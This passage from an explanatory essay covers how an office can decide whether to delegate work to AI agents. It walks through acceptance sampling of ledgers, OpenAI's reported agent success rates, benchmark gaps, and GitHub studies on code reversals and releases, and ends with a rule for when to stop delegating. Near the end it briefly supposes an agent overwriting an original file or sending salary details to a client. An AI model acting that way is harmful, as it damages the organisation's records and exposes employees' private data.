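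C(D,i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N,n)

and the chance of accepting the batch is the sum of this for every i from 0 to c.

Suppose a large company receives 1,000 ledgers at a time from its agents. An accountant thoroughly checks 50 and accepts the batch if no more than one is bad. If two or more are bad, accountants check the whole batch and fix any errors they find.

| Bad ledgers in the batch | Chance of accepting the batch | Average share still bad afterwards |
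|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 74% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

The last column never rises above about 1.6%, however bad the batches are, because the worst ones nearly always trigger a full check. The company doesn't need to know the agent's failure rate to get this limit. But the limit is an average over many batches, and a single accepted batch can be worse.

The method needs a random sample and a dependable inspection. If the accountant catches only 80% of the bad ledgers in the sample, a batch in which 5% of the ledgers are bad has about a 40% chance of acceptance instead of 27%. A tired reviewer is more likely to miss a misapplied rule than a factory gauge is to miss an oversized bolt.

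Agents' work also differs from a production run in other ways. Passing one batch is weak evidence about the next if the supplier has changed the model in between, or if the new ledgers come from a country with different tax rules. A defect count, like a success rate, doesn't reflect how serious each defect is. A company that has already paid employees from its ledgers also can't undo the payments as easily as a factory can send back a rejected batch. The company therefore has to check a sample before anyone uses the work, which loses some of the time the agent saved.

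Sampling can also work within one ledger, where its value depends on the type of error. If the agent has wrongly cut thirty hotel claims out of 400, a random sample of 50 claims has a 98% chance of including at least one, and finding one leads the manager to the rest. If the agent has dropped a single train ticket, a sample of 50 from the original claims has only a 12.5% chance of including it, and a sample from the new ledger has none because the entry is no longer there.

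Sampling therefore takes little effort and suits routine work in which a missed error does little harm. Leaving 950 of 1,000 ledgers unchecked is hard to justify when one missed error could cost $20,000.

### How OpenAI counts completed tasks

A company that delegates regularly can also learn from its own records. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Because success varied so much by type of work, an overall average would be a poor guide to any one type.

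OpenAI's researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that this could explain some of the gain. The rise therefore doesn't measure how much the agents improved. An office's success rate would also rise if it stopped delegating hotel claims, even with the same agent.

The reported success rates also depend on how OpenAI judges success. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September, says that an AI agent classified the outcomes and that the success rates excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures. If those also exclude uncertain cases, and a third of all tasks were uncertain, a measured rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from 31% to 64%. Silent errors are a particular problem because a flawed task that looks successful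 to both the researcher and the classifier counts as a success.

Most offices also don't need an agent to work "without human help". In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If the intervention was only a one-line hint, the agent may still have saved most of a day's work.

This affects how the 46% bears on the cost condition. If only 46% of ledgers were acceptable and each unacceptable one that was caught needed a $200 repair, the expected cost with a $2,000 loss per missed error would be $352, more than the accountant's price. If a $20 hint could fix the failures the review caught, the expected cost would be $275. OpenAI's researchers can sensibly delegate tasks that agents fail half the time if the failures are easy to notice and correct.

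Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with benchmark results and calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks 33 times longer in projections based on METR's benchmark than in OpenAI's own work. The exact ratio depends on converting one capability index into METR's time horizons, and some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason for an office to trust its own records more than a benchmark when deciding what to delegate.

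More delegation also means more to check. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. If checking a workday of agent output took an hour, each researcher would spend nearly six hours a day checking. Researchers complained of "AI slop" in interviews. Some errors surface only after publication. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised another fourteen.

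### Reversals, releases and use

An easier way to measure quality is to count how often people undo finished work. Despite lighter human review at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Both measures should have risen if lenient review had let through a lot of broken code.

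Reversal rates are still weak evidence that quality held up. People reverse a change only after they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. A program that mistakenly applied the hotel limit to the price with tax could run for years without anyone reversing it. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code is to maintain. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not a slow one. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) gives some reason to look for slower effects, because programmers in the open-source projects it examined changed agents' code more over time than human-written code. More rewriting could mean that the code was poorer, or just that people use agents for features that were going to change anyway.

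Another approach is to count what reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to autonomous agents, saved 180% more sets of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

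Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a single stage where both have equal weight, this gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI-assisted work coming in and H is the human effort applied to it, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited A raises it by no more than 26%. An office whose agents produce twice as many ledgers will similarly sign off few extra ones if the same accountant has to approve them all.

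The number of releases doesn't measure quality, because one release can contain a single correction or a year of new features. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where an agent's work could be valuable.

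### A rule for stopping

An office should decide in advance what would make it stop delegating, because a cheap agent and a growing backlog make it tempting to excuse each failure. Rearranging the cost condition gives the largest share of bad work at which delegation still pays:

b = (person − agent − review) / (d × repair + (1 − d) × loss)

With the earlier prices and a $5,000 loss per missed error, the limit is $250 / $1,160, or about 22%. For a $20,000 loss it is 6%.

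The manager then needs a way to tell whether the agent has crossed the limit. With a $5,000 loss, the manager could have an accountant thoroughly check 20 randomly chosen ledgers each quarter and suspend delegation if five or more are bad. An agent with a true failure rate of 10% would trigger this rule only 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 30% would trigger it 76% of the time. But over ten quarters, the agent with the 10% rate would have about a 36% chance of at least one false alarm, so the office should check a larger sample before it gives up on an agent that triggers the rule. A 6% limit would need a much larger sample, since small samples provide little information about low failure rates.

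Some failures should stop the work immediately. If the agent overwrites an original file or sends salary details to a client, the manager can remove its access before investigating. A new model version or a revised travel policy calls for a milder response, such as checking every ledger again until the agent has built a new track record.

The rule can also cover the reviewers. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and decide beforehand which changes can go through without human review. If the accountant can properly check 30 ledgers a week and the agent delivers 60, the manager can hold back half of them or pay for more review. The decision to delegate relied on an 80% catch rate, which would no longer be valid if the accountant approved all 60 at a glance.
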